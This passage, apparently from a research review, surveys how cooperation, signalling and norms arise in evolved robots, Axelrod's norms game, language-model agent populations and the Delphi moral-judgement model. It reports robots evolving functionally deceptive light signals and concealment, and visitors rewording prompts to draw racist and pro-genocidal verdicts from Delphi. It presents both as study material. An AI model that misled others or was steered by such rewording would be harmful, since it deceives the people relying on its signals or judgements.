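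| Colony members | Parents chosen from | Where robots came to use the light | Foraging, compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Near the food or near the poison | Better |
| Clones | Best individuals | Near the food or, less consistently, near the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near the food or, less consistently, near the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from the food | Worse |

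Either high relatedness or colony-level selection was therefore enough for useful signals to evolve. However, among the control runs, unrelated robots selected by colony foraged worst, probably because poor foragers became parents whenever their colony did well.

Two opposite conventions appeared among clones selected by colony. In 12 runs, robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. Food signals worked better, with an average score of about 260 against 197 for poison signals. No population switched conventions during the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response would have ruined communication. Selection can thus leave a group with a worse convention than it could have had.

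### Robots that mislead and robots that keep quiet

In the colonies of unrelated robots selected by individual score, robots lit up far from the food. The light still attracted the others in 17 of the 20 runs, even though they should have learned to ignore or avoid it.

Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction to blue light came first. Early robots flashed at random, but because they gathered at the food, most of the light came from there, and following it was a good way to find food. Once robots followed the light, any robot that flashed elsewhere could draw competitors away from the food. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if the light had become a poor guide.

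Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested this account in a follow-up study, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They first forced unrelated robots to flash at random, and within ten generations the robots had become attracted to blue light. When they then let the flashing evolve, the light's usefulness as a guide to the food peaked in generation 16 and then fell sharply. By about generation 50, robots were flashing less near the food than anywhere else.

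The robots never entirely stopped revealing the food's location. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by flashing near the food. Selection for concealment therefore weakened until random mutations balanced it. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% lit up there more than half the time.

These results show deception only if deception is defined by its effects. *After 150 years of watching* calls the robots functionally deceptive and notes that such behaviour can emerge at a low level of complexity. The networks in the 2007 experiment had ten inputs wired directly to three outputs, with nothing that could represent another robot's beliefs. The robots were therefore hardly misleading others on purpose, though other robots went to the wrong place as a result.

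In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011) found that highly related robots reliably signalled where the food was, while unrelated robots signalled unreliably. How often the robots signalled was a poor predictor of reliability, so researchers have to judge the honesty of evolved agents by comparing their signals with the facts rather than by counting them.

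### Boldness, vengefulness and punishment

Human societies also use punishment to control behaviour. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this in "An Evolutionary Approach to Norms" (1986). Under his definition, a norm exists when people usually act in a certain way and are often punished when they are seen not to. The definition does not require anyone to act for the sake of the norm.

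Axelrod's norms game has 20 agents, each with two inherited traits. Boldness is how much risk of being seen an agent will take, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. Both take one of eight values from 0 to 1. In every round, each agent gets one chance to defect, and the probability that any given agent will see it is drawn at random. The agent defects if its boldness is higher than that probability. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. An agent loses 9 points each time it is punished and 2 each time it punishes another.

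Suppose an agent with a boldness of 5/7 has a 50% chance of being seen by each of the others. Since 5/7 is more than 0.5, it defects. Say that ten of the other 19 agents see this. If their vengefulness is 2/7, about three of them will punish. The results for this one defection are:

- The defector gains 3 and loses 27, for a total of −24.
- Each of the three punishers loses 1 from the defection and 2 from punishing, for a total of −3.
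- Each of the other 16 agents loses only 1.

Defecting clearly didn't benefit the agents that did it here, and neither did punishing defectors. Everyone benefits if defectors become rarer, but only the punishers make a sacrifice to achieve this, so punishment creates a second social dilemma on top of the first.

After four rounds, agents that score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one below leave none, and the rest leave one. Some of the copies then mutate slightly. Vengefulness tends to decline because agents that don't punish score higher, and once it is low enough, bolder agents score higher. If everyone defects and nobody punishes, each agent gains 3 and loses 19 per round, a total of −16, compared with 0 if everyone cooperates.

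Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. An agent that sees a defection and does nothing may itself be seen, with the same probability as the original defection. Each agent that sees this punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness, giving up 2 points to take 9 from it. In the example, a witness who does nothing can expect about nine of the 18 other agents to see it and two or three of these to punish it, so it loses about 23 points. It would lose only 2 by punishing the defector. Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations, and the norm took hold every time.

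### What happened over a million generations

Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt both models and ran each one 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which Axelrod's computers could not have done. They confirmed that the norm collapses without metanorms. With metanorms, the norm was in place after 100 generations in almost every run, but it usually collapsed as the runs continued.

The norm against defection collapses because it succeeds in suppressing defection. When boldness is very low, agents defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen. An agent that sees such a defection is just as unlikely to be caught ignoring it, so forgiving agents score higher by not punishing, and they spread. There are also long periods without defections, when every agent has the same score whatever its vengefulness, so vengefulness can drift downwards by chance. When defections return, too few agents may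 be left to punish them.

The short-term result also depended on particular settings. An agent can gain 3 points from defecting in a round, but it can in principle lose 3,078 by failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the cost and severity of punishment for not punishing by ten, the norm quickly collapsed. They consider these lower values more realistic, and quote the observation that people may grumble at a colleague who arrives late, but seldom at those who fail to complain about it. The norm also collapsed sooner when the mutation rate was ten times lower, or when parents were chosen by another standard method, in which two random agents compete and the one with the higher score leaves a copy.

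By contrast, raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 kept the norm in place in almost every run. The larger reward tempted agents to keep breaking the norm, sometimes in plain view, so failing to punish remained dangerous. Norms may therefore last longer when agents break them regularly.

Another crucial assumption is that a single trait controls both kinds of punishment. If the two could evolve separately, an agent could punish defectors without giving up payoff to punish anyone else. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would then be unlikely to survive in the long run. A later replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's results but found that the two kinds of punishment didn't have to be linked. Whether they do remains unsettled, and given the model's history, it seems worth checking any answer over long runs and under several selection rules.

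A lasting punishment system does not necessarily support good behaviour. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in their 1992 paper "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups". In Axelrod's game, agents punish an act that hurts everyone else, but the same threats could have suppressed a harmless act if he had made agents punish that instead.

### Evolving what an agent finds rewarding

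The robots and Axelrod's agents inherited their behaviour and learned nothing during their lives. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) combined evolution with gradient-based training. Evolution shaped what each agent found rewarding, and reinforcement learning then shaped how the agent behaved.

The agents played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, they collect apples, which stop growing if a distant reservoir fills with waste. Cleaning the reservoir earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents that pick everything at once destroy the supply. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to deduct 50 from another, so it can punish freeloaders.

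Each agent learns from a total reward,

total reward = apples and penalties + u(f),

where f lists how well each player has been doing lately, or how well each expects to do soon. The function u is a tiny neural network with two hidden neurons, and evolution sets its weights. Earlier work had given agents a dislike of inequality that researchers wrote by hand. Here evolution could find such a preference, or a completely different one.

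Suppose an agent gives up five apples to clean, which lets each of the four others collect five more. If u gives it half a point for every apple that others collect, its total reward changes by −5 + 10 = +5, and reinforcement learning makes cleaning more probable. But its fitness counts only its own apples and penalties, so its fitness falls by five. A groupmate without this reward keeps picking and gains five apples from the cleaning.

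With random groups, evolution should therefore remove generous rewards, for the same reason it removed helpers in the first example. Wang and colleagues cite this prediction from evolutionary theory as their reason for giving the population more structure, which they tried in two ways.

In the first, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped them with others of similar rank. If all five members of a group clean as in the example, each gives up five apples and gains 20 from the others. This is a greenbeard arrangement, and it depends on an honest measure of cooperation. In Cleanup, the program counted how many steps each agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, it treated agents that earned less than their group's average as cooperative, though some of them could simply have been bad at collecting apples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't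 normally observe such a signal. The experiments with unrelated robots suggest that letting agents supply the signal themselves would be risky.

The second method evolved the reward networks in a separate population from the policies. For each game, the program picked one reward network and gave it to all five players, who kept their own policies. It scored each policy on that player's result and the reward network on the group's total. A selfish reward network never shared a game with generous ones, so it could no longer benefit from them.

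Wang and colleagues report that this method resolved the dilemmas without a hand-written social reward. The policies still competed on their individual results, but they had learned from a reward that took the others into account. This resembles the human case in the previous section, where selection produced people who care about their friends for reasons other than having more descendants.

### The designer's choice of structure

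In the signalling experiments, the researchers gave every robot the same body, the same kind of network and the same points for food and poison, and did not score honesty. They changed only which robots shared a colony and which became parents, and this determined whether the robots' lights helped or misled. By changing the mix of clones, Waibel and colleagues likewise controlled whether generosity evolved.

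Besides the fitness function, a designer chooses who meets whom, what agents can find out about each other, and whose success counts towards selection. These choices help determine which behaviour survives. According to *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a swarm performs better on its user's objective when each robot's interests are more closely aligned with the group's welfare. A designer who wants cooperation can create that alignment deliberately. Random matching and selection for the highest individual scores are also design choices, and in these experiments they favoured agents that kept their food and misled their neighbours.

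## Do norms emerge when language-model agents are selected?

Populations of language-model agents can become more cooperative under selection, but none of the experiments below shows that selection created the norms they follow. The robots in the previous section began with random weights, so any generosity had to evolve. Language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about fairness, reputation and punishing cheats before selection begins, and most models in use have also been trained on human preferences.

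In these experiments the model's weights stay frozen, and each generation passes on a strategy, a moral disposition or a list of rules as text. Selection can make some of this text more common, but the model that writes and acts on it had already learned about human norms before the first generation.

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) gives an idea of the norms that language models have before any selection. When models judged people who had helped or refused to help someone, many of their verdicts matched norms known from research on reputation, such as image scoring, which means approving of anyone who helps and disapproving of anyone who refuses. The verdicts also shifted with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, and more so with the context.

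### Generosity in the donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in random pairs. One agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give up, and the other receives double that amount. Agents switch roles each round. They would finish with an average of 30,720 units if every donor gave everything, and with 10 if no donor gave anything.

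No two agents meet twice, so an agent can't repay its donor directly and has to rely on reputation. The donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away last time, what that earlier partner had given before, and so on, up to three steps back. The extra steps matter because giving nothing to a miser looks better than giving nothing to a generous partner.

Each agent writes its strategy in one sentence before play. After play, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each modifies those strategies to write its own. This continues for ten generations.

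Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times with each of three models. Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, they rose for a while in several runs and then collapsed. Strategies also changed. One first-generation Claude agent began by giving 40%, while one from the tenth generation began by giving 62%, calculated later gifts from a weighted average of the donations it could see, and gave less to recipients who had given little. In the corresponding GPT-4o examples, the opening gift fell from 20% to 6%.

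Even Claude's populations became cooperative in only three of the five runs. First-generation agents gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in those runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity to avoid ending in mutual refusal. Five runs are too few to locate such a threshold, but if it exists, the outcome depends largely on how generous the model's agents are before selection begins.

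In another version of the experiment, donors could also punish recipients by spending some units to destroy twice as many of theirs. Claude's agents did better in this version, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters, a handful of times across all five runs. The threat alone may have been enough, or the improvement may have been luck, given how much the runs varied. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. The results for GPT-4o's agents hardly changed.

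Cooperation depended on information about reputation. When donors saw only the recipient's latest gift, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and did not increase among Gemini agents.

### Selection or rewriting?

New agents in the donor game modify old strategies instead of copying them. In Claude's best run, the new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and in GPT-4o's, often less generous. Average generosity could therefore rise even if the program chose the survivors at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out. There is also some sign of selection, since generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of Claude's best run, compared with two of GPT-4o's.

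*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included the missing control, though its agents did arithmetic instead of sharing. Each population had twenty agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions given to the model. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, and the same model wrote their prompts by revising those of the most profitable agents. One market fined agents for wrong answers, while another charged them for every token they wrote. The control was a neutral condition in which the program randomly chose which agents to remove and which agents' prompts to revise.

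Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. In the neutral condition, it rose from 38% to 67%. That rise wasn't statistically significant with ten runs, but if it is real, rewriting alone could explain about half of the improvement in the market with fines. The fall to 10% is much clearer evidence of selection because it went in the opposite direction from the change in the neutral condition.

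No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so none could have planned around the rule. Charging for tokens favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", and accuracy collapsed because the model needs to write out its working to multiply large numbers. In the same way, a population could lose a moral habit that uses tokens, such as writing out how a choice would affect others.

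### Newer models and larger groups

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four models released in 2025 and 2026, using the design from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). Each model writes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma. It then turns them into code, so the agents follow fixed rules during play.

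A population starts with four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral agents. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied, and each copy replaces another agent, until all 12 agents share one attitude. If payoffs had no effect, each attitude would win a third of the time. With selection, aggressive agents won between 2% and 27% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. Cooperative agents won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents won most often in the other two.

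The cooperative strategies succeeded because they were conditional. Those from GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, nearly always cooperated with one another but cooperated with aggressive opponents less than 3% of the time. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, so these strategies had the familiar advantage of reciprocity between partners who meet repeatedly. Much of the disadvantage of aggression disappeared when the program reversed 10% of moves at random, with aggressive agents winning 14% to 40% of the time.

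Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found a less encouraging result when three recent models played games about shared resources and common risks. Agents tended to imitate whoever earned more, and in larger groups this led to mostly selfish populations with low welfare. This is probably because an agent in a two-player game can withhold help from a partner who cheated, but withholding a contribution in a large group hurts everyone. The two studies also used different selection rules, so group size may not fully explain the difference in results.

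### Four moral types in a hunter-gatherer society

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, gave agents their moral dispositions directly. Their simulated society starts with eight agents, two of each type:

- **Selfish** agents care only about themselves. They have children but don't look after them.
- **Kin-focused** agents also care for their relatives.
- **Reciprocal** agents care for others who show similar moral concern.
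- **Universal** agents care for everyone.

Agents can gather plants safely or hunt animals, which provides more food but risks injury. Hunting works better in groups. Agents can also talk, share food, rob and fight, and they die if their health reaches zero. Healthy adults can reproduce, though this leaves them somewhat worse off, and their children inherit their moral type without mutation. Selection can therefore make a type more or less common, but no new type can appear. Each agent's prompt describes its type, and part of the program checks the agent's plans against that description.

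For each type, the table shows how many runs still had at least one living member after 80 steps. Several types could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

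The program told agents who their parents and children were, so they could direct help to their family, as Hamilton's rule favours. When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents benefited from the help of universal agents and used their own surplus for their children. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents shared with one another and excluded freeloaders. Kin-focused agents often missed hunts when there was less time to communicate, because they waited for explicit offers to team up.

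Zhou and colleagues explain part of this pattern by the difficulty of moral judgement. A reciprocal agent has to work out who deserves help, which takes time and sometimes goes wrong. A universal agent helps everyone, so it doesn't have to make this judgement, and other agents can easily interpret its behaviour. When the program hid the agents' types, some reciprocal agents mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones, and universal agents survived in all four runs.

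The idea is plausible, but the results support it only weakly. If universal agents had a 50% chance of surviving each run, as in the setting with plentiful food, they would still survive all four runs about 6% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also count limited communication as a case where judgement takes a lot of effort and universal agents survive most often, but reciprocal agents survived there in three runs and universal agents in two.

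Another reported effect is the self-purging of selfish agents. In the setting with scarce food, selfish agents occasionally killed each other, reasoning that another selfish agent would never help them and was a dangerous competitor. Kin-focused agents sometimes attacked selfish ones for similar reasons. These killings were rare, and the agents could see each other's moral labels, which real cheats don't usually carry.

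Selfish agents survived in only four of the 20 runs, fewer than any other type, so selection worked against them in this simulated world. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that each agent's behaviour follows from its instructions, and that only the rise and fall of the types is emergent. The experiment compares the survival of four moralities that people had already described, using a language model that could already interpret the word "selfish".

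### Evolving a group's written rules

Other experiments evolve the rules themselves and score them by how well the whole group does. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, call such a list of rules a constitution. Six agents on a small grid gather materials for two team projects. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so sabotaging a rival can help an agent survive. The score is

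S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C,

where P is the share of the projects completed, V is the share of agents still alive and C measures attacks and thefts. Negative totals count as zero. The overseer always eliminates four of the six agents, so the highest possible score is 0.6.

The search started from rules that encouraged sabotage. In each of 30 rounds, a language model saw a constitution and its results, including the level of conflict, and wrote an improved version. This is the same prompt evolution described earlier for single agents, but with fitness based on a group's result. Kumar and colleagues compared the winner with the starting rules, with three rules that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, and with a constitution that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt.

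| Constitution | Score | Projects completed | Conflict | Actions spent on messages or gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 0.000 | 26% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules, in order of priority:

1. Deposit any material the team needs immediately.
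2. Stay above the lowest contributor.
3. Gather needed material when carrying none.
4. Move toward whatever the team lacks most.
5. Give surplus material to nearby teammates.
6. Announce only rich finds.
7. Don't attack or steal unless attacked.

Most of these rules are instructions for working efficiently. Agents that had to be helpful and honest spent most of their turns announcing what they were going to do, whereas agents with the evolved rules simply acted. The comparison with Claude is less fair than it looks, because Claude's prompt described the game but not the scoring formula, and Claude got no feedback on its rules.

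The rule against attacks is the most obviously moral one, but selection probably contributed little to it. The score penalised conflict, the language model had access to the conflict rate, and according to the detailed log, conflict disappeared in the first round. A single edit by a model that had already learned that attacks are harmful would be enough to produce the rule.

Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared evolved rules with rules that the agents proposed and voted on during play. In their public goods game, each of six players receives ten tokens per round and can put any number of them into a shared pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players. Each contributed token therefore increases the group's total, but returns only a quarter of a token to the player who contributed it.

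The rules in the winning evolved constitution were to contribute all ten tokens, punish players who contributed less, and announce the intention to contribute fully. This constitution scored higher than the agents' own rules. Niranjani and colleagues emphasise that evolution discovered punishment, while agents proposed it in none of 30 runs with voting. However, the prompt for the evolutionary search already listed punishment as an available action and stated that full contribution was best for the group. Only one of the three games in the voting runs had a dedicated punishment action, and one of the rules the paper quotes from those runs is a 5% penalty for low contributions.

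They then changed the multiplier without evolving new rules. At 0.75, every contribution reduces the group's total payoff, so the best rule for the group is to contribute nothing.

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents voted on | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules went from best to worst because agents kept following them after the reason for them no longer applied. Agents that could revise their rules did better at a multiplier of 0.75. In two-way trading, neither kind of rule helped significantly.

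### How to tell emergence from recall

In 2025, Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg responded to a study of social conventions in populations of language models. They argued that emergent behaviour in language models can't be distinguished from data leakage, so a model may only be reproducing what it read in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) agrees that data contamination is an important problem for this kind of research, but denies that it explains the study's main results.

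The problem is especially serious for games such as the donor game and the prisoner's dilemma, because researchers have published a lot about which strategies succeed in them. A cooperative norm could come from this literature, from a general tendency to be nice, from the model's reasoning about the payoffs, or from selection. Several controls could help separate these explanations.

Choosing survivors at random removes selection but keeps the rewriting. If generosity still rises just as much, selection didn't cause the rise. Researchers could apply Pilgrim and colleagues' design to the donor game with little change.

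**Altered payoffs** test whether a norm depends on its usefulness. Vallinder and Hughes multiplied gifts by 1.5 and by 3, and Claude's agents still became more generous. But gifts benefit the group at both values, so a remembered norm and an evolved one would lead to the same result. A multiplier of 0.5 would be more informative, because generosity would then make everyone poorer. Niranjani and colleagues made contributions harmful but kept the old rules. Running the search again at a multiplier of 0.75 would show whether the new rules still called for full contribution. Even if they didn't, the model might have worked out the change from the payoffs, without selection, so the test also needs a control in which survivors are chosen at random.

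**Relabelled games** make recall harder. In Zúñiga Bolívar's study, models sometimes wrote strategies for a real-world story, such as a trade negotiation, and then translated those strategies back into the prisoner's dilemma. Starting from equal numbers, aggressive agents won more often with the story than with the standard prompt for all four models. Their share of wins rose from 2% to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 2% to 12% for GPT-5.4 Mini, with smaller rises for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the cooperation therefore seems to depend on how the prompt presents the game. However, the extra translation step could also have changed the strategies, and a model may still recognise the game despite the story.

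The most direct test would use models without the relevant training, but these are hard to obtain. A base model, which has been trained to predict text but not further trained on human preferences, could show how much the later training contributes. Its training text would still cover fairness and probably the prisoner's dilemma. Removing that knowledge would mean training a new model on text that leaves out these subjects, and moral language is so common that little ordinary text would be left.

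The case for selection is stronger when the winning rule is useful only in one particular environment, because the model is less likely to have read it before. In the grid experiment, the best score rose from 0.254 in round 11 to 0.577 in round 23, when the search found the rule to deposit materials before doing anything else. Claude's constitution contained only a vaguer version of this rule. The search wasn't needed to find the ban on attacks, which was already in the human-written constitution. A control with randomly chosen parents would still be needed to separate the effect of selection from the language model's response to feedback.

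## How do evolved agents differ from models trained on human moral judgements?

Most of the differences come from the training target. A model trained on human judgements learns which verdicts people give. It can give a verdict on almost any situation, but it picks up people's prejudices. An agent selected for the consequences of its behaviour learns whatever worked in its environment, whether or not people would approve. The search method, evolutionary or gradient-based, has smaller effects, although it can determine whether identical agents learn to help each other.

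### How Delphi learned its verdicts

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, the best-known model trained on human moral judgements. Delphi was built to predict how people would judge everyday situations. Given a short description of a situation, it returns a short judgement. For example, it labels "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad.

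Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contain about 1.7 million examples, mostly from an earlier dataset called Social Chemistry. Crowdworkers wrote that dataset's rules of thumb, such as that running the blender at 5am is rude, about situations from Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of short stories. Jiang and colleagues split each rule into an action and a judgement, then produced more examples automatically by adding context, turning statements into questions and reversing some of the rules. For example, the correct answer to the reversed rule "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" is "no, it is kind". Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules yielded roughly 1.5 million examples, so the Norm Bank represents far fewer separate opinions than its size suggests.

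Jiang and colleagues used ordinary supervised learning, with the crowdworkers' judgements as the right answers. They started from an 11-billion-parameter language model that could already answer common-sense questions, and trained it for about three days.

In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on unseen examples from the Norm Bank, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. But Delphi had been trained on judgements of this kind, while GPT-4 was given none in its prompt. Adding examples to the prompt of the older GPT-3 raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 82.8%, so part of Delphi's lead probably came from training on the format and the crowdworkers' tastes. GPT-4 is also now several generations old.

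Delphi reached 86.9% with only about 1,400 examples, a thousandth of the training set, compared with 93.2% with the full set. The original language model must already have contained most of what it needed to predict these judgements, which fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning often activates existing abilities.

### What rewording does to a verdict

Delphi takes account of context, often sensibly. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context to test this. When they added context to a simple situation, Delphi's judgement always shifted in the same direction as people's. Agreement was 74.5% when the size of the shift also had to match.

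Details that shouldn't matter can change the answer too, as the 2021 paper shows with these examples:

| Situation | Delphi's judgement |
|---|---|
| Practising drums at 12:15pm | Okay |
| Practising drums at 12:30pm | Rude |
| Torturing a cat in secret | Cruel |
| Torturing a cat if others don't see it | Okay |
| Performing genocide | Wrong |
| Performing genocide if it creates jobs | Okay |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the last kind of mistake to word associations. A harmless phrase that usually accompanies good actions can make a terrible action look acceptable to the model. The accuracy figure hardly reflects such failures, because the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, and crowdworkers had little reason to write examples that pair genocide with economic benefits. Visitors to the public website soon tried prompts of this kind. According to Carnegie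 Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, they found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and the website added a disclaimer within days.

Delphi also shows biases when statements are worded normally. The researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, producing statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, but with 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people. It disagreed with none of those about gender or sexual orientation. When the statements read "should have the right" instead of "have the right", the overall disagreement rate fell to 0.2%. Many of the disagreements may therefore reflect how the world is rather than how people think it should be.

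Most of the crowdworkers were educated white Americans, and Delphi is less accurate about customs outside the US. For example, it classifies eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

### Describing moral opinion or prescribing conduct

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that no improvement in accuracy would make a model trained on human moral judgements safe. They distinguish describing people's moral opinions ("most people think this is wrong") from prescribing conduct ("this is wrong"). Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a descriptive model, but its answers are worded as prescriptions. Talat and colleagues conclude that a system that produces moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms.

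They also object to averaging opinions, because a majority's moral view may be wrong. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can come close to the truth, but the ox has a weight that anyone can check. In some parts of Europe, most people hold prejudices against Roma people, and a model trained on nineteenth-century opinions could have learned justifications of slavery. Moral views change partly because people argue with the majority. Nobody can argue with an averaged verdict or hold anyone responsible for it, since no single person gave it.

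Other objections are that the short descriptions in the data leave out context that might matter, and that some of the judgements aren't about morality. For example, Delphi classifies drinking soy milk as bad if you are allergic to soy. That is good health advice, but an allergic person who drinks it hasn't done anything unethical.

Jiang and colleagues reply by comparing Delphi with the World Values Survey, which reports people's moral views in many countries without endorsing them. They don't support using Delphi to make real decisions. Talat and colleagues had also argued that one can't build a consistent ethical system from contradictory judgements. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers start from conflicting intuitions and work toward consistent principles. In John Rawls's version of this method, which they adopt, philosophers revise principles and judgements about cases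 in light of each other, so a principle of justice can override a popular prejudice.

The comparison with a survey works well when people only study Delphi's answers, but less well when another program acts on them. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to pick the more moral of several candidate sentences while a language model wrote a story, and other researchers used it to guide agents in text-based games. In both cases, a prediction of people's opinions helps decide what a system does, which is the role that worried Talat and colleagues. Delphi also only begins the process described in the reply about Rawls, because its training collects judgements without testing them against principles.

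### From moral verdicts to preferences

Chat models learn from human judgements as well, but the judgements concern their own replies. The reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback usually predicts people's choice between two replies, A and B, with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)),

where R_A and R_B are the rewards for the two replies. If 70% of people prefer A, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If people split evenly, the difference is zero.

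An even split in moral judgements can reflect either strong disagreement or no preference, as Liwei Jiang pointed out in a joint talk with Zeerak Talat, *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality* (2023). If one person approves of lying to protect a friend's feelings because it helps the friend, and another disapproves because people should be honest, the average is neutral. It's also neutral if neither of them cares whether someone wears a blue shirt. The formula above likewise gives a difference of zero in both cases.

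Jiang's slides present a model called Kaleido as one way to keep such disagreements visible. It lists the values, rights and duties that bear on a situation and estimates whether each one counts for or against the action, without giving a verdict. If a man drives far over the speed limit to get his wife to hospital, her well-being counts in favour, while safety and respect for the law count against. GPT-4 wrote the training lists, and human annotators judged 91% of them correct. The lists don't settle how to weigh the considerations, so a chat model that has to help the driver must still weigh them.

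Unlike Delphi, the reward model used in preference training learns only partly from moral approval, because people may prefer a reply for being clearer, longer or more flattering as well as for being kinder. But preference training directly changes how the model responds to people, whereas Delphi's training changes only its verdicts.

### Do models act as they judge?

A model that gives good moral verdicts may still behave badly, because a question about an action and an opportunity to perform it are different inputs to the network. Training that improves the model's verdicts needn't improve its behaviour. People are inconsistent in this way too. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment by Francis and colleagues in which participants made different choices when reading a moral dilemma than when acting it out in virtual reality.

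The experiments on safety skills described earlier provide indirect evidence of a gap between recognising harm and avoiding it. Evolved written skills made Qwen3.5-4B refuse far more harmful requests with its weights unchanged. The model must already have been able to recognise many of those requests as harmful when given suitable instructions, yet it often carried them out when it had no such instructions. Some of the improvement may have come from instructions that told the model what to count as harmful, so the experiments don't measure the gap exactly.

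The way researchers present a choice also affects what models do. In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiments, for example, disguising the prisoner's dilemma as a story helped aggressive strategies win, although the payoffs were the same. A model that condemns betrayal in the abstract might therefore still write a strategy that betrays a trading partner.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) studies the conflict more directly by putting language-model agents in games where a moral norm and the agent's own payoff favour different choices, and by varying the moral setting and the opponent's behaviour. Earlier work it reviews found that moral constraints can make models more cooperative but also easier for selfish agents to exploit. To measure how often a model's moves contradict its moral judgements, a researcher would have to test both, by asking the model whether a particular move is wrong and then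 seeing whether it makes that move in a separate conversation.

### Putting moral rewards and evolution in the same picture

Delphi was trained by gradient descent to match human moral judgements, while the evolved robots were selected according to the consequences of their behaviour. The two therefore differ in both method and target. Systems trained by gradient descent on consequences, or selected for matching human judgements, help to separate the effects of the method from those of the target.

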